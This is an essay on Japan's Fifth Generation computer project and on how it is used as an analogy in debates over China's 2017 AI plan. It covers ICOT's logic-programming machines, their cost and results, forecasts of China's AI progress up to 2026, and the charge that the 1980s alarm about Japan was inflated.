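# Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as an analogy in debates about an AI race with China

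## Japan's project, China's plan and what the comparison claims

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence (AI). Many American computer experts described it as a threat to their country's lead in computing, and governments in the United States and Europe responded with large research programmes of their own. The Japanese machines were not a commercial success. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Since then writers have used the Japanese project as a precedent, some to predict how China will fare and others to argue about how the United States should react. The value of the precedent depends first on how closely the Chinese plan resembles the Fifth Generation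 project.

### A computer built for logic

Engineers of the period sorted computers into generations by their parts: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips that packed more circuits together. All of these generations used the design named after the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a processor takes instructions from memory and carries them out one after another. MITI wanted its fifth generation to depart from this design. Between 1979 and 1981 a committee of specialists held well over a hundred meetings on what should come next, according to project researcher Koichi Furukawa, whose overview is extracted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). In October 1981 the Japanese presented their plan to foreign researchers at a conference in Tokyo.

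By then Japanese computers were about as good as foreign ones, and officials were debating whether national projects should keep helping firms catch up or attempt riskier, original science. In his draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, discussed a book that had raised the alarm about the project in the United States. He noted that many people, including some in Japan, thought the country had relied too much on imported science and technology. The project was partly a response to that criticism.

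MITI gave the work to a new body in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which opened on 14 April 1982. Eight electronics firms, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba, backed it and lent it researchers for three years at a time. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted that everyone else be under 35. The American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck visited that August. Their alarming book, *The fifth generation* (1984), describes forty people at long tables, sharing two Apple IIs, a few minicomputers and some terminals.

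The Fifth Generation project's technical plan depended on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them, instead of carrying out steps the programmer has listed. Suppose the facts are "Hanako is a parent of Ken" and "Ken is a parent of Yui", and the rule is "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z". If a user asks who is a grandparent of Yui, the machine doesn't need a separate procedure for finding grandparents. It applies the rule by looking for a parent of one of Yui's parents. The facts list Ken as Yui's parent and Hanako as Ken's, so the answer is Hanako.

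Each such step is a logical inference, and the planners measured their machine's speed in inferences per second. They aimed for a prototype with a thousand processors that would perform between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second, when a typical workstation performed about 100,000. The processors would share the work, so if the facts list two parents for Yui, one processor can search for the mother's parents while another searches for the father's. A logic language would sit between hardware and software, so that engineers could design the machine around the language and programmers could write all the other software in it.

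The planners allowed three years for basic technologies, four for subsystems and three for the whole prototype. The researchers began with Prolog, the standard logic language, but it had no built-in way to do several things at once, which Furukawa calls a serious problem. One of the researchers, Kazunori Ueda, designed a simpler language in which the program commits to one applicable rule and drops the alternatives. This made parallel work manageable but gave up some of the free search for answers that had made logic programming attractive. Ueda's design became the core of KL1, the language for which ICOT built its parallel machines.

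### The bill and the results

Estimates of the project's cost differ by a factor of two, mostly because they use different exchange rates and because some report planned spending and others actual spending. Furukawa's yearly budgets add up to about ¥8 billion for the initial stage, ¥22 billion for the middle stage, ¥21 billion for 1989 to 1991, and ¥3.6 billion for an eleventh year that MITI added for evaluation and improvement. The total is about ¥54 billion, all from MITI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) gives ¥54.15 billion and converts it to $416.54 million, which implies a rate of 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of roughly 250 yen, the same amount would be less than $220 million.

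The safest figure for the cost of the project proper is about ¥54 billion, or a little over $400 million at the exchange rates of the early 1990s. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's figure of $450 million is the sum that the Japanese government announced in 1981. At that year's exchange rate it was about ¥100 billion, nearly twice what MITI went on to spend, and the two dollar figures are close only because the yen rose so much in between. A figure of $850 million also circulates, for example on an anonymous web page, *House · ICOT (Japan's Fifth Generation)*, which also gives the cost as ¥54 billion. Those two amounts would be equal only at about 64 yen to the dollar, a rate the yen has never reached. The $850 million probably includes the money that industry was expected to add, since Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that companies would match the government's share or double it. *Artificial Intelligence: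 Comeback Chance for Japanese Manufacturing*, a Japanese essay of 2015, gives ¥57 billion, which probably includes the two-year follow-on project that ran until 1995. The project's cost was modest by the industry's standards, since IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982.

By 1992 ICOT had built five working models of its parallel computer, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. The plan had called for 1,000 processors. The machines reached 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. They ran an operating system of about 133,000 lines of KL1, as well as a database system, a theorem prover and trial applications in chip design, genetics and legal reasoning.

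The project's reputation as a failure dates from the same year. A June 1992 *New York Times* story, which Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government was giving the software away. Fuchi told the paper that critics at home and abroad now faulted his team "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The main problem was that makers of ordinary processors improved them so quickly that a special machine had lost most of its advantage by the time it was ready. Anyone who wanted to run a large KL1 program also needed ICOT's own hardware, and ICOT began working on moving the programs to standard computers only in the follow-on project.

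In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the Bristol computer scientist Warren put part of the blame on the planning. Warren credited the project with a major scientific impact, but thought that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance and that fixed phases and hardware deadlines had kept ICOT from changing course.

### Judged by whose aims?

Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, described several ways to judge the project, which lead to very different verdicts. An accountant checking the 1981 list of targets would find, in Bibel's opinion, that ICOT had reached all the central ones. An economist would have to call the project "a total failure", because its economic impact was close to zero. A journalist would compare it with what the public had been led to expect, and here the first report had done damage, because it included, for political reasons, a broad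 vision of intelligent machines that readers mistook for the final targets. Bibel preferred to judge the project as a scientist, by what the world would have lacked without it, and called it an outstanding success. He had shared Fuchi's enthusiasm for logic since 1979 and admitted that readers might think him biased.

The historian Colin Garvey takes this defence furthest. *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (2019) describes the Fifth Generation as the first large national AI project free of both military influence and the profit motive. It was open and international, in Garvey's account, and had no plan for commercial products. Garvey holds that American experts invented the economic threat, and that later observers called the project a failure because the threat had not come true. Evan Donahue writes in *The Next Generation Computer* that American visitors to Tokyo did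 not find the concerns of American AI reflected in the work, and so did not recognise that the Japanese researchers had a different aim, an AI more closely integrated into society and the economy.

Both are right that ICOT was never meant to bring a product to market. Furukawa's account of the planning, which mentions contributions to world science, supports them, as does MITI's appeal to foreign institutes to take part. But the project also had an economic motive. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote Japanese planners who hoped it would give their country "bargaining power", and Donahue's own summary describes MITI's purpose as overtaking the American computer industry. The researchers also expected logic programming on special parallel machines to become the basis of later computing, which did not happen outside a circle of specialists. It seems fair to say that ICOT met most of its engineering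 targets and trained many engineers, but that its central technical idea did not succeed. The word "failure" is accurate for that idea and for the commercial results, but misleading for the rest of the project.

### The Chinese plan of 2017

China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017). The plan sets three targets. By 2020, China's AI was to match the most advanced in the world. By 2025, the country was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications, with AI as the main force behind industrial upgrading. By 2030, it was to reach world-leading levels in theory, technology and application and become the world's "primary AI innovation center".

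The plan sets output targets for each date. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion at the 2017 exchange rate) in 2030. The figures for related industries are 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan. These targets measure the industry's size but don't define "world-leading", so observers could reasonably disagree in 2030 about whether China had achieved it. The Japanese planners' target of a thousand processors left less room for disagreement.

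A leading group for reform of the science system coordinates the plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the main research projects through a special office, and a committee advises on strategy. Companies lead commercial development. Under a principle translated as "Market-Dominant", they choose the technical approach, while the government limits itself to planning, regulation and support. The plan states plainly that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few first-rate specialists.

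| | Fifth Generation project | 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A prototype computer for knowledge processing; original science from Japan | World leadership in AI research and industry by 2030, with uses from medicine to policing |
| Money | About ¥54 billion, all from MITI | No total in the chapter on resources; state funds, market finance and private capital |
| Technical commitment | Logic programming on purpose-built parallel machines | Eight fields of basic theory and a long list of applications |
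| Military role | None | Transfer of technology in both directions between civilian and defence work |
| Openness to foreigners | Invitations to foreign institutes, international conferences, free software | Foreign research centres in China, recruitment abroad, purchases of foreign firms, shared open-source software |

Both governments had watched their industries catch up with the West, decided that the next step was to originate something, and set a three-stage timetable of a decade or more. But Japan planned to build one machine, while China planned to transform its whole economy. ICOT depended on a single approach to AI. The State Council's list runs from machine learning and swarm intelligence to brain-inspired and quantum computing, so a wrong guess about one would not ruin the others. The State Council also ordered yearly assessments and adjustments as technology changed, which is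 roughly what Warren had found missing in Japan's project. Such a broad plan can still go wrong, by spreading money too thinly or by failing to supply the chips on which everything else depends, but these failures would be different from Japan's.

The State Council asked for AI that would support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment, while ICOT did no such work. The two programmes look similar on paper on the question of openness, but MITI stressed what Japan would contribute to others, while the State Council wrote of building a "first-mover advantage" and protecting national security.

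### Three claims

Writers use the comparison to argue for three conclusions, which need separate evidence.

One use of the comparison is to forecast that China's plan will fail as Japan's project did. Anyone who makes this forecast has to say in what sense the Japanese project failed, identify the cause, and show that the same cause is present in China. The usual explanation is that officials commit a country to one technology years before anyone can know whether it is the right one. *The New York Times* drew that lesson in 1992, when it wrote that Japan's ability to stay the course had turned from an asset into a liability.

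Another conclusion is that people now describe China's capabilities or intentions as more dangerous than the evidence warrants. This depends on whether Americans in the 1980s had good grounds for their fear at the time, and whether the grounds today are any better, not on how the Japanese project turned out. A warning about counter-programmes, the research programmes that governments start or promote as answers to a rival's, concerns the country that reacts. Such a programme may waste money even if the rival is formidable, or do some good even if the rival turns out to be harmless.

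If Garvey is right that the project was never a bid for commercial dominance, its lack of commercial success is poor evidence that government plans miss their goals, and the forecast loses much of its support. The warning about inflated alarm becomes stronger, because Americans would have been alarmed by something the Japanese were not attempting. A writer cannot comfortably use the plain story of failure to support the forecast and Garvey's history to support the warning, because the two accounts disagree about Japan's aims.

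Garvey (2018) judges the claims separately. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* calls the Japanese threat empty and harshly criticises Western researchers who used it to raise money, but grants that the Chinese threat "may have some substance behind it", citing China's goal for 2030, its investment in research and the link between its civilian and military work. This position is defensible, and it means that the warning about counter-programmes can be right even where the reassurance about the rival is wrong.

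The comparison also overlaps with two others common in arguments about China, the Sputnik moment and the arms race. Garvey likens the way Americans presented the Japanese project to the reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. In a later paper, *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), he describes the AI competition of the 1980s as an arms race that lasted over a decade, and looks to it for lessons about the present one between the United States and China. The Fifth Generation project is cited sometimes as an example of an arms race and sometimes as evidence that talk of a race is overdone.

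Some writers cite the Fifth Generation project itself, while others recall only that Americans once expected Japan to overtake them. The second group is referring to the wider Japan scare of the 1980s and early 1990s, which was mostly about cars and consumer electronics, where Japanese firms were winning customers from American ones. The scare faded when Japan's economy slumped in the early 1990s, and the slump had nothing to do with whether logic programming was a sound choice. The scare is useful for studying how Americans respond to a rising competitor, but it is much weaker evidence than the project about what becomes of a government's AI plan.

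## Will China's plan fail as Japan's did?

Writers who predict that China's plan will fail as Japan's did assume that China shares the cause of Japan's failure. But they name different causes, which lead to different predictions. If Japan failed because officials bet on the wrong technique, China should end up with technology that nobody wants. If Japan was good at imitating and poor at inventing, Chinese firms should follow the leaders without passing them. If new technology spread too slowly through Japan's economy, China could build excellent AI models and still gain little from them.

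### A bet on the wrong technique

In September 2018 the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog published a guest post titled *A.I. parity with the West in 2020*. The guest blogger had read a column by Kenneth Church, a language researcher who had just joined the Chinese search company Baidu. *Emerging trends* (Church, 2018) described a "bold government plan for AI" with milestones for 2020, 2025 and 2030, which reminded the blogger of the Fifth Generation project. He quoted a report from 35 years earlier in which the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro called ICOT's ten-year plan revolutionary. The blogger had worked on logic programming himself. He recalled that by the time his first book came out in 1992, the field was "pretty much dead" and an American reviewer had rejected his grant proposal as "too European". He says only that he isn't Gelman, but he was probably Bob Carpenter, since *Bob Carpenter's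 Publications* lists a 1989 thesis and a 1992 first book, which match the dates in the post.

The two plans are similar in form, as he noticed: both were government plans with a horizon of about ten years and a series of dated milestones. But ICOT's central idea failed because it committed the project to logic programming on purpose-built machines, and the State Council made no such commitment. Besides the mainstream techniques in its plan, China has supported some unusual ones. Hannas and Chang, in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, describe a state-backed effort to reach breakthroughs by modelling human cognition. Most Chinese firms now concentrate on large language models. If these turn out to be a dead end, American firms, which have spent more on them, will have made the same mistake.

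The arrival of those models was a fair test of whether the plan had tied China to earlier kinds of AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, said in EIG's podcast *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) that a few years earlier a conversation about AI policy would have been about computer vision and facial recognition. A country that had trained its specialists only for those fields would have missed the change. Chinese firms were only slightly late. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and according to Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Chinese labs released over a hundred large language models in the first half of 2023.

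Officials could still lock in an outdated technique by imposing technical standards too early. Ding raised this danger in a 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*. He used the economist Paul David's term "blind giant" for a government that sets standards before it understands the technology.

The closest parallel with ICOT is probably in hardware. ICOT's machines lost their advantage because ordinary processors improved so fast, and Chinese developers who use domestic AI chips face similar competition from Nvidia, the American company whose chips most of the industry prefers. But Japan's planners chose special hardware on scientific grounds, whereas American export controls leave Chinese firms little choice. China's software is also less at risk, because a finished language model is a file of numbers that other chips can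 run after some engineering work, while large KL1 programs needed ICOT's own machines.

### Good at copying, poor at inventing

The Oxford scholars Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made a fuller version of the forecast in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2020. They thought China was even less likely to overtake the United States in AI than Japan had been to dominate computing. They compared China with Japan during the wider Japan scare, and opened with a 1988 newspaper report in which American experts concluded that the United States had lost its wide lead in computers.

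Frey and Osborne took their main argument from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. A country that is behind can make a lot of progress by adopting foreign technology, and a strong state helps because officials can see what needs building. A country at the frontier has nothing left to copy, and its progress depends on many people trying things whose results nobody can plan. Frey and Osborne thought that the Soviet Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had all partly caught up and then failed to switch from copying to this kind of experimenting.

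They put China in the same group, partly based on patents. Chinese filings had surged, but about 10% of all patents account for about 90% of the total value, and none of the 100 most cited patents since 2003 came from China. They described Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as copies of Facebook, Amazon and Google.

Frey and Osborne disputed the common view at the time that China's huge supply of data would give it the lead. They argued that data are mostly useful for the problem they were collected for, so surveillance records do little for drug discovery or self-driving cars. They expected the next advance to come from systems that learn from less data. They noted that DeepMind's Go program had to play many millions of games against itself before it could beat a human champion. Plentiful data might even harm China by tying it to a kind of AI that needs a lot of data, much as cheap oil had tied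 carmakers to the petrol engine.

They thought censorship would hold China back further, because innovation depends on people exchanging ideas freely and breaking rules. Japan had failed to overtake the United States even without censorship, so they considered China's chances worse.

That last step works only if a shortage of radical ideas held Japan back, and the Fifth Generation project doesn't clearly support that claim. ICOT's researchers tried a radical idea of their own, and it didn't succeed. This could mean that switching from imitation to invention is hard, or that most radical bets fail wherever people make them, and a single case can't show which explanation is right.

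### China's standing in 2026

Frey and Osborne have been right so far on the narrow question of which country leads. Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many tests into one index of capability. Every model at the top of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

The lag continued in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI (2026) later judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model roughly half a year older. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington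 think tank, estimated the lag at three to twelve months in a report that appeared in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

Other figures for the gap are much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In June 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-run China Daily was reporting about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

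These percentages are consistent with the lags in months. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier, scored 154.0, a difference of 6 per cent. OpenAI's o3 had already passed DeepSeek's score in April, so the same difference amounts to more than seven months of progress. Months are the better measure because the size of a percentage depends on where an index's makers set its zero.

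The choice of test matters too. V4 was roughly level with American models on the tests DeepSeek reported, but it fell behind on some tests of reasoning, software engineering and hacking in a set that CAISI had fixed in advance. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later a British and American government study gave K3 32.2 per cent for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3's score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so CAISI gave it a wider margin of error than the others.

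The contrast with Japan is much sharper commercially. In 1992 the Japanese government was giving away ICOT's software, which was not what Japan's own computer industry wanted. Chinese firms also give away much of their work, as open-weight models that anyone can download and run. But Chinese models have won over some companies in the United States by being cheaper, according to the introduction to the translation in Huxiu. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of the software maker Mozilla, told Axios that American labs would have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models unless they saw the models as a serious competitive threat.

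Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, support the same conclusion. American models there cost up to 17 times as much as comparable Chinese ones, according to the think-tank report in Huxiu. Models from the phone maker Xiaomi reached nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic within a year, according to Mehran Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). But OpenRouter's customers shop around, and big companies that buy directly from one supplier may behave differently.

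Frey and Osborne's other predictions have a mixed record. They were right that China's data would not be decisive. Chinese developers began with a shortage, because there is more high-quality text in English than in Chinese, and Ding says they eased it by training on both. But Frey and Osborne also expected data-hungry methods to run into diminishing returns, and those methods have kept improving. Patents and a history of copying turned out to be poor predictors of what Chinese firms could do next. Censorship hindered these firms but did not stop them. Draft rules of April 2023 required developers to verify the truth of their training data, and the government later relaxed some provisions.

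Frey and Osborne's diagnosis may still be correct. Chinese firms are known largely for doing similar work with less computing power and at a lower price, which is refinement more than radical invention. But Frey and Osborne seem to have underestimated how far refinement can take a country when a follower half a year behind can win customers in the leader's own market.

China's progress against the State Council's timetable is similarly mixed. Judged by its best general models, China in 2026 had not reached the parity planned for 2020. But it had a good claim to lead in some areas, as planned for 2025, particularly in open-weight models and video. Gul ranks ByteDance's Seedance among the most capable video systems. The plan is behind schedule by this measure, but its outcome is very different from ICOT's.

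A shortage of chips could still set China back. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Chinese developers have some ways around the shortage. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained without any Nvidia hardware, and within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter. If a chip shortage does widen the gap, the forecast of failure will come true for a reason that didn't apply to Japan, which was a leading chip producer in the 1980s.

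### Technology that spreads too slowly

Ding thinks that Frey and Osborne asked the wrong question. He argues that their pessimism about China and the warnings of people who expect China to win both assume that leadership goes to whichever country makes the next breakthrough. His own theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving and come to be used across most of an economy. He argues that what matters with these technologies is diffusion, their spread through the economy after they are invented.

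Diffusion is slow because firms have to reorganise around the new technology. In the EIG podcast, Ding describes factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric one but left the old shafts and belts in place. They gained little until they gave each machine its own power source and rearranged the factory floor. This kind of work depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few great inventors. In the late nineteenth century the best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates, but the United States trained a wider base of mechanical engineers and became the leading economy.

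Japan is one of Ding's main cases. Its productivity rose from about 30 per cent of the American level to within 5 per cent, and its firms led the world in consumer electronics and, for a time, in cars. But Japan didn't lead in using computers across other industries, and its service sector lagged. Ding blames a shortage of software engineers. The education ministry tried to control the software curriculum centrally, and strict immigration rules kept foreign programmers out. In the United States, universities set their own courses and firms hired from abroad.

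This is one possible explanation of why Japan as a whole didn't overtake the United States; others include the economic slump of the early 1990s. It explains little about ICOT, because faster diffusion would not have helped a machine that had no clear advantage over ordinary ones.

Ding sees a similar weakness in China, which he calls an "AI implementation gap": the country is much better at producing advances in AI than at using them throughout its economy. His comparisons with the United States include these:

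| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using cloud computing, 2018 | Less than half the American rate | Over 85 per cent |
| Rank in a UN agency's index of access to and use of information technology | 83rd | 16th |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI venue, 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |
| AI papers written jointly by industry and universities, 2015–2019 | Less than half the American number | Most in the world |

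Cloud computing matters because many firms will use it to access AI. Large state-owned companies in China have been reluctant to hand their data to outside providers, and internet controls cut small firms off from foreign services. Ding also cites a 2023 Chinese trade report that found many industrial companies were making no real use of large models, partly because of the cost of adapting them. China's education ministry approved an AI degree in 2018, and universities across the country quickly adopted it. Ding compares this to Japan's central control of software teaching, and he cites a Chinese white paper that found many of these universities lack the computers and data for practical training.

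The evidence is suggestive but old. Ding's figures for China run from 2013 to 2023 and mostly measure earlier technologies, so they predate the cheap open-weight models that have since reduced the cost of adoption. Ding acknowledges that adoption is slow in other countries too. In a 2024 survey, only 7 per cent of Americans and 1 per cent of Japanese used ChatGPT every day. Gul describes Chinese developers as more concerned than American ones with practical uses and with spreading AI through the economy. Chinese models' success on OpenRouter shows that developers choose them, but not whether Chinese factories and offices are adopting AI.

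Ding was still making his case in December 2025, in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?*, and his forecast remains the least tested of the three. In the Stanford HAI interview, he suggested that AI might take four decades to show up in national productivity, so 2030 would be much too early to judge. If, as his theory holds, using AI matters more than inventing it, an American company that saves money with a Chinese model is helping the American economy.

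Ding says in the EIG podcast that people in American national security circles have resisted the theory. They think AI may differ from electricity because AI systems can help build better ones. A country slightly ahead could then pull away quickly and gain a decisive military advantage before the technology had spread far. If they are right, a seven-month lag matters a great deal, and Japan's experience with office computers is a poor guide to the outcome.

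### The plan and the companies

All three forecasts judge the 2017 plan by the performance of Chinese AI, but private companies produced most of the results. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Other models came from Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, and Meituan, which delivers meals. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models and argues that this gives the country no single point of failure. ICOT, by contrast, was a single institute with a single approach. The private sector also supplied much of the money. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, yet by July 2026 investors valued it at about $65 billion, according to CAISI.

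A defender of the plan could reply that the State Council had told companies to lead, so their success is what it intended. Z.ai also came out of Tsinghua, a public university, and the government subsidised cloud computing and expanded AI teaching. But the plan deserves credit only if these companies would have done much worse without it, which is hard to show when American companies reached the same point sooner under different policies.

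A forecast that China's plan will fail is also hard to test, because the plan covers so much that almost any outcome could count for or against it. The Fifth Generation project, by contrast, had its own budget and a machine that engineers could test, and its disappointing end didn't prevent Japanese electronics firms from doing well in other fields. DeepSeek's success is therefore only weak evidence for state planning, and it will be equally weak evidence against it if Chinese labs fall further behind because they lack chips.

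## Was the alarm inflated then, and is it now?

Americans have to decide how worried to be about Chinese AI long before anyone can judge the 2017 plan. The charge of threat inflation, or exaggerating the danger from a rival, is well founded for Japan's Fifth Generation project but applies only in part to China. Critics of the present alarm often argue that in the 1980s, people who stood to gain warned the country of a threat that the Japanese project did not pose. They say the public should discount today's warnings about China because they sound the same.

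### Who warned about Japan

In his 2018 essay, Garvey traces the warning largely to Edward Feigenbaum. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), had been the main funder of American AI since the late 1950s. It cut its funding in the early 1970s, after leading researchers had failed to keep promises such as a computer chess champion within ten years. By Garvey's account, Feigenbaum saw that a threat might win back funding when further promises would not. In an invited speech at the Tokyo conference in October 1981, he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. After returning home, he toured computer science departments at his own expense to raise the alarm.

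Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck argued in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth. Japan had few natural resources, so in their view it had no choice but to dominate computing and build a "knowledge industry". They concluded that its AI project was a bid to become "the dominant industrial power in the world", and that the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". The step from need to dominance is weak, because a country can badly need an industry without being able to dominate it. They proposed a large American project, which they compared to the space shuttle programme and called essential to national defence.

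In a 2007 interview with fellow AI researcher Nils Nilsson, published by the Computer History Museum (2013), Feigenbaum said he had seen the Japanese plan early and thought it interesting enough to write about. He was open that his audience included members of Congress and officials who would have to fund AI research. The book sold about 500,000 copies, counting unauthorised translations. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico came with his staff to ask whether the Japanese were a real problem. Feigenbaum said the book "definitely helped sell" the Strategic Computing programme, DARPA's answer to Japan. He also described Japan's aim as closing the gap with Americans in computing, which is much milder than the bid for industrial dominance described in the book.

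Feigenbaum wanted money for his field, and he had helped to found two companies that sold AI software. But Garvey's description of him as "starved of funding" doesn't fit the interview, in which Feigenbaum says that DARPA had strongly supported his own Stanford project all along. His change of tone between Tokyo and the United States doesn't prove that he was insincere either, because someone who admired the Japanese project and feared that Washington would do nothing could honestly have given both speeches.

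McCorduck had more ordinary reasons for writing about the project. In *This Could Be Important* (McCorduck, 2019), she recalls that another book of hers was falling through when Feigenbaum told her about it in 1982. Books about Japan were selling well, her agent sent the proposal to sixteen publishers, and Addison-Wesley won the auction. When she saw ICOT that summer, the enterprise struck her as "terribly fragile". At Hitachi she heard that the company hadn't wanted to join and that MITI had "made them do it", although NEC was determined to make the project succeed. She wrote this decades later, knowing how the project ended, so hindsight may have affected her account.

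### What a reader could have known in 1983

Showing that the alarm was inflated, and not just wrong in hindsight, requires evidence that people had at the time. The best such evidence is Joseph Weizenbaum's review in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT who had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation. He reminded readers that in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, had announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed. If that claim had been true, the Japanese would have had little left to do. He thought the prospects of anything like full success were "very dim" if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. He expected the Japanese to build remarkable hardware within the decade, but "nothing radically in advance of American designs".

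Weizenbaum's forecast was good. He based it on AI's record of broken promises rather than a close study of ICOT's designs, and he disliked the field so much that he would probably have doubted any such project. Still, he gave general readers sound reasons for doubt in the year the book came out.

Weizenbaum also examined Feigenbaum and McCorduck's case for an American project. They had quoted a Pentagon official who offered to fund one if they could think of a good defence application. They insisted there were other compelling reasons too, but Weizenbaum found only military ones in the next forty pages. Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that computers would one day manage air battles like the recent one in which Israel had shot down 79 Syrian aircraft without a loss, and that precise weapons would save money because an army would need fewer of them. They also argued that the Pentagon needed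 early access to the new technology and the power to shape it, and that the country could not lose it to the Japanese, whom they thought casual about secrecy.

These reasons reflected a fear of relying on a foreign country for something the armed forces would need. None of them depended on Japan being a military danger. Weizenbaum asked whether there were "really no choices other than that 'we' win or lose". This was an early objection to what critics now call race framing, the habit of describing AI development as a contest that one country will win.

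In December the magazine printed a letter from Feigenbaum and McCorduck, along with Weizenbaum's reply. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called him "the Torquemada of computing" and teased him for taking seriously a comic passage about robots that listen to old people's stories. They did not answer his point about defence money. Weizenbaum complained that they had also ignored his charges of poor scholarship, including that they had cited no document for a claim about John von Neumann.

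Some of the exaggeration came from Tokyo. Weizenbaum quoted Tohru Moto-oka, the project's titular head, as promising that the new computers would take over physical labour and eliminate "distortions in values". An American who believed this could have been alarmed even if they had nothing to gain from the alarm. The fear soon reached hobbyists. Creative Computing (1984) told its readers that the "vital battlefield" was now the international marketplace and that Japan planned to use the accumulated knowledge of civilisation to win a leading role in world trade.

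Feigenbaum helped correct the record in 1993, when he and Howard Shrobe of MIT evaluated the project. In McCorduck's summary, they found that it had done little to advance knowledge-based systems, the part of AI for which Feigenbaum was known. ICOT had dropped its goals for natural language, and the useful applications it hoped for had not appeared.

### Old warnings with a new name

Today's alarm about China resembles the 1980s alarm about Japan. *What the 1980s 'Japan Panic' Tells Us About Today's 'China Threat'* (2026) is a column from The Diplomat, reproduced by QOSHE, by Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale. It opens with a passage that calls China "a nation of engineers" and the United States one of lawyers, and describes disturbing signs that China has set out on the economic conquest of America. Daum then reveals that the columnist Jack Anderson wrote the passage about Japan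 in 1988, and that he himself changed only the names. He also recalls Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, warning that American children might be left to "sweep up around Japanese computers".

Daum's examples are about trade and industry and belong to the wider Japan scare. Adam Thierer discusses the Fifth Generation project itself in *‘Japan Inc.’ and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse*, a June 2021 Mercatus Center essay. He lists Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book among the works that predicted Japanese superiority in new technologies, and he counts the project among MITI's bad bets. He writes that MITI shut it down after ten years, which sounds like a cancellation, but the ending was planned.

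His better example is high-definition television. Japan had working prototypes by 1979, and in 1988 Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade official in the Reagan administration, wrote that no Americans were even in the contest. But the Japanese system was analogue, and by 1994 Japan had to accept that the digital format American developers favoured would win. Prestowitz has since published a book about the struggle with China for global leadership.

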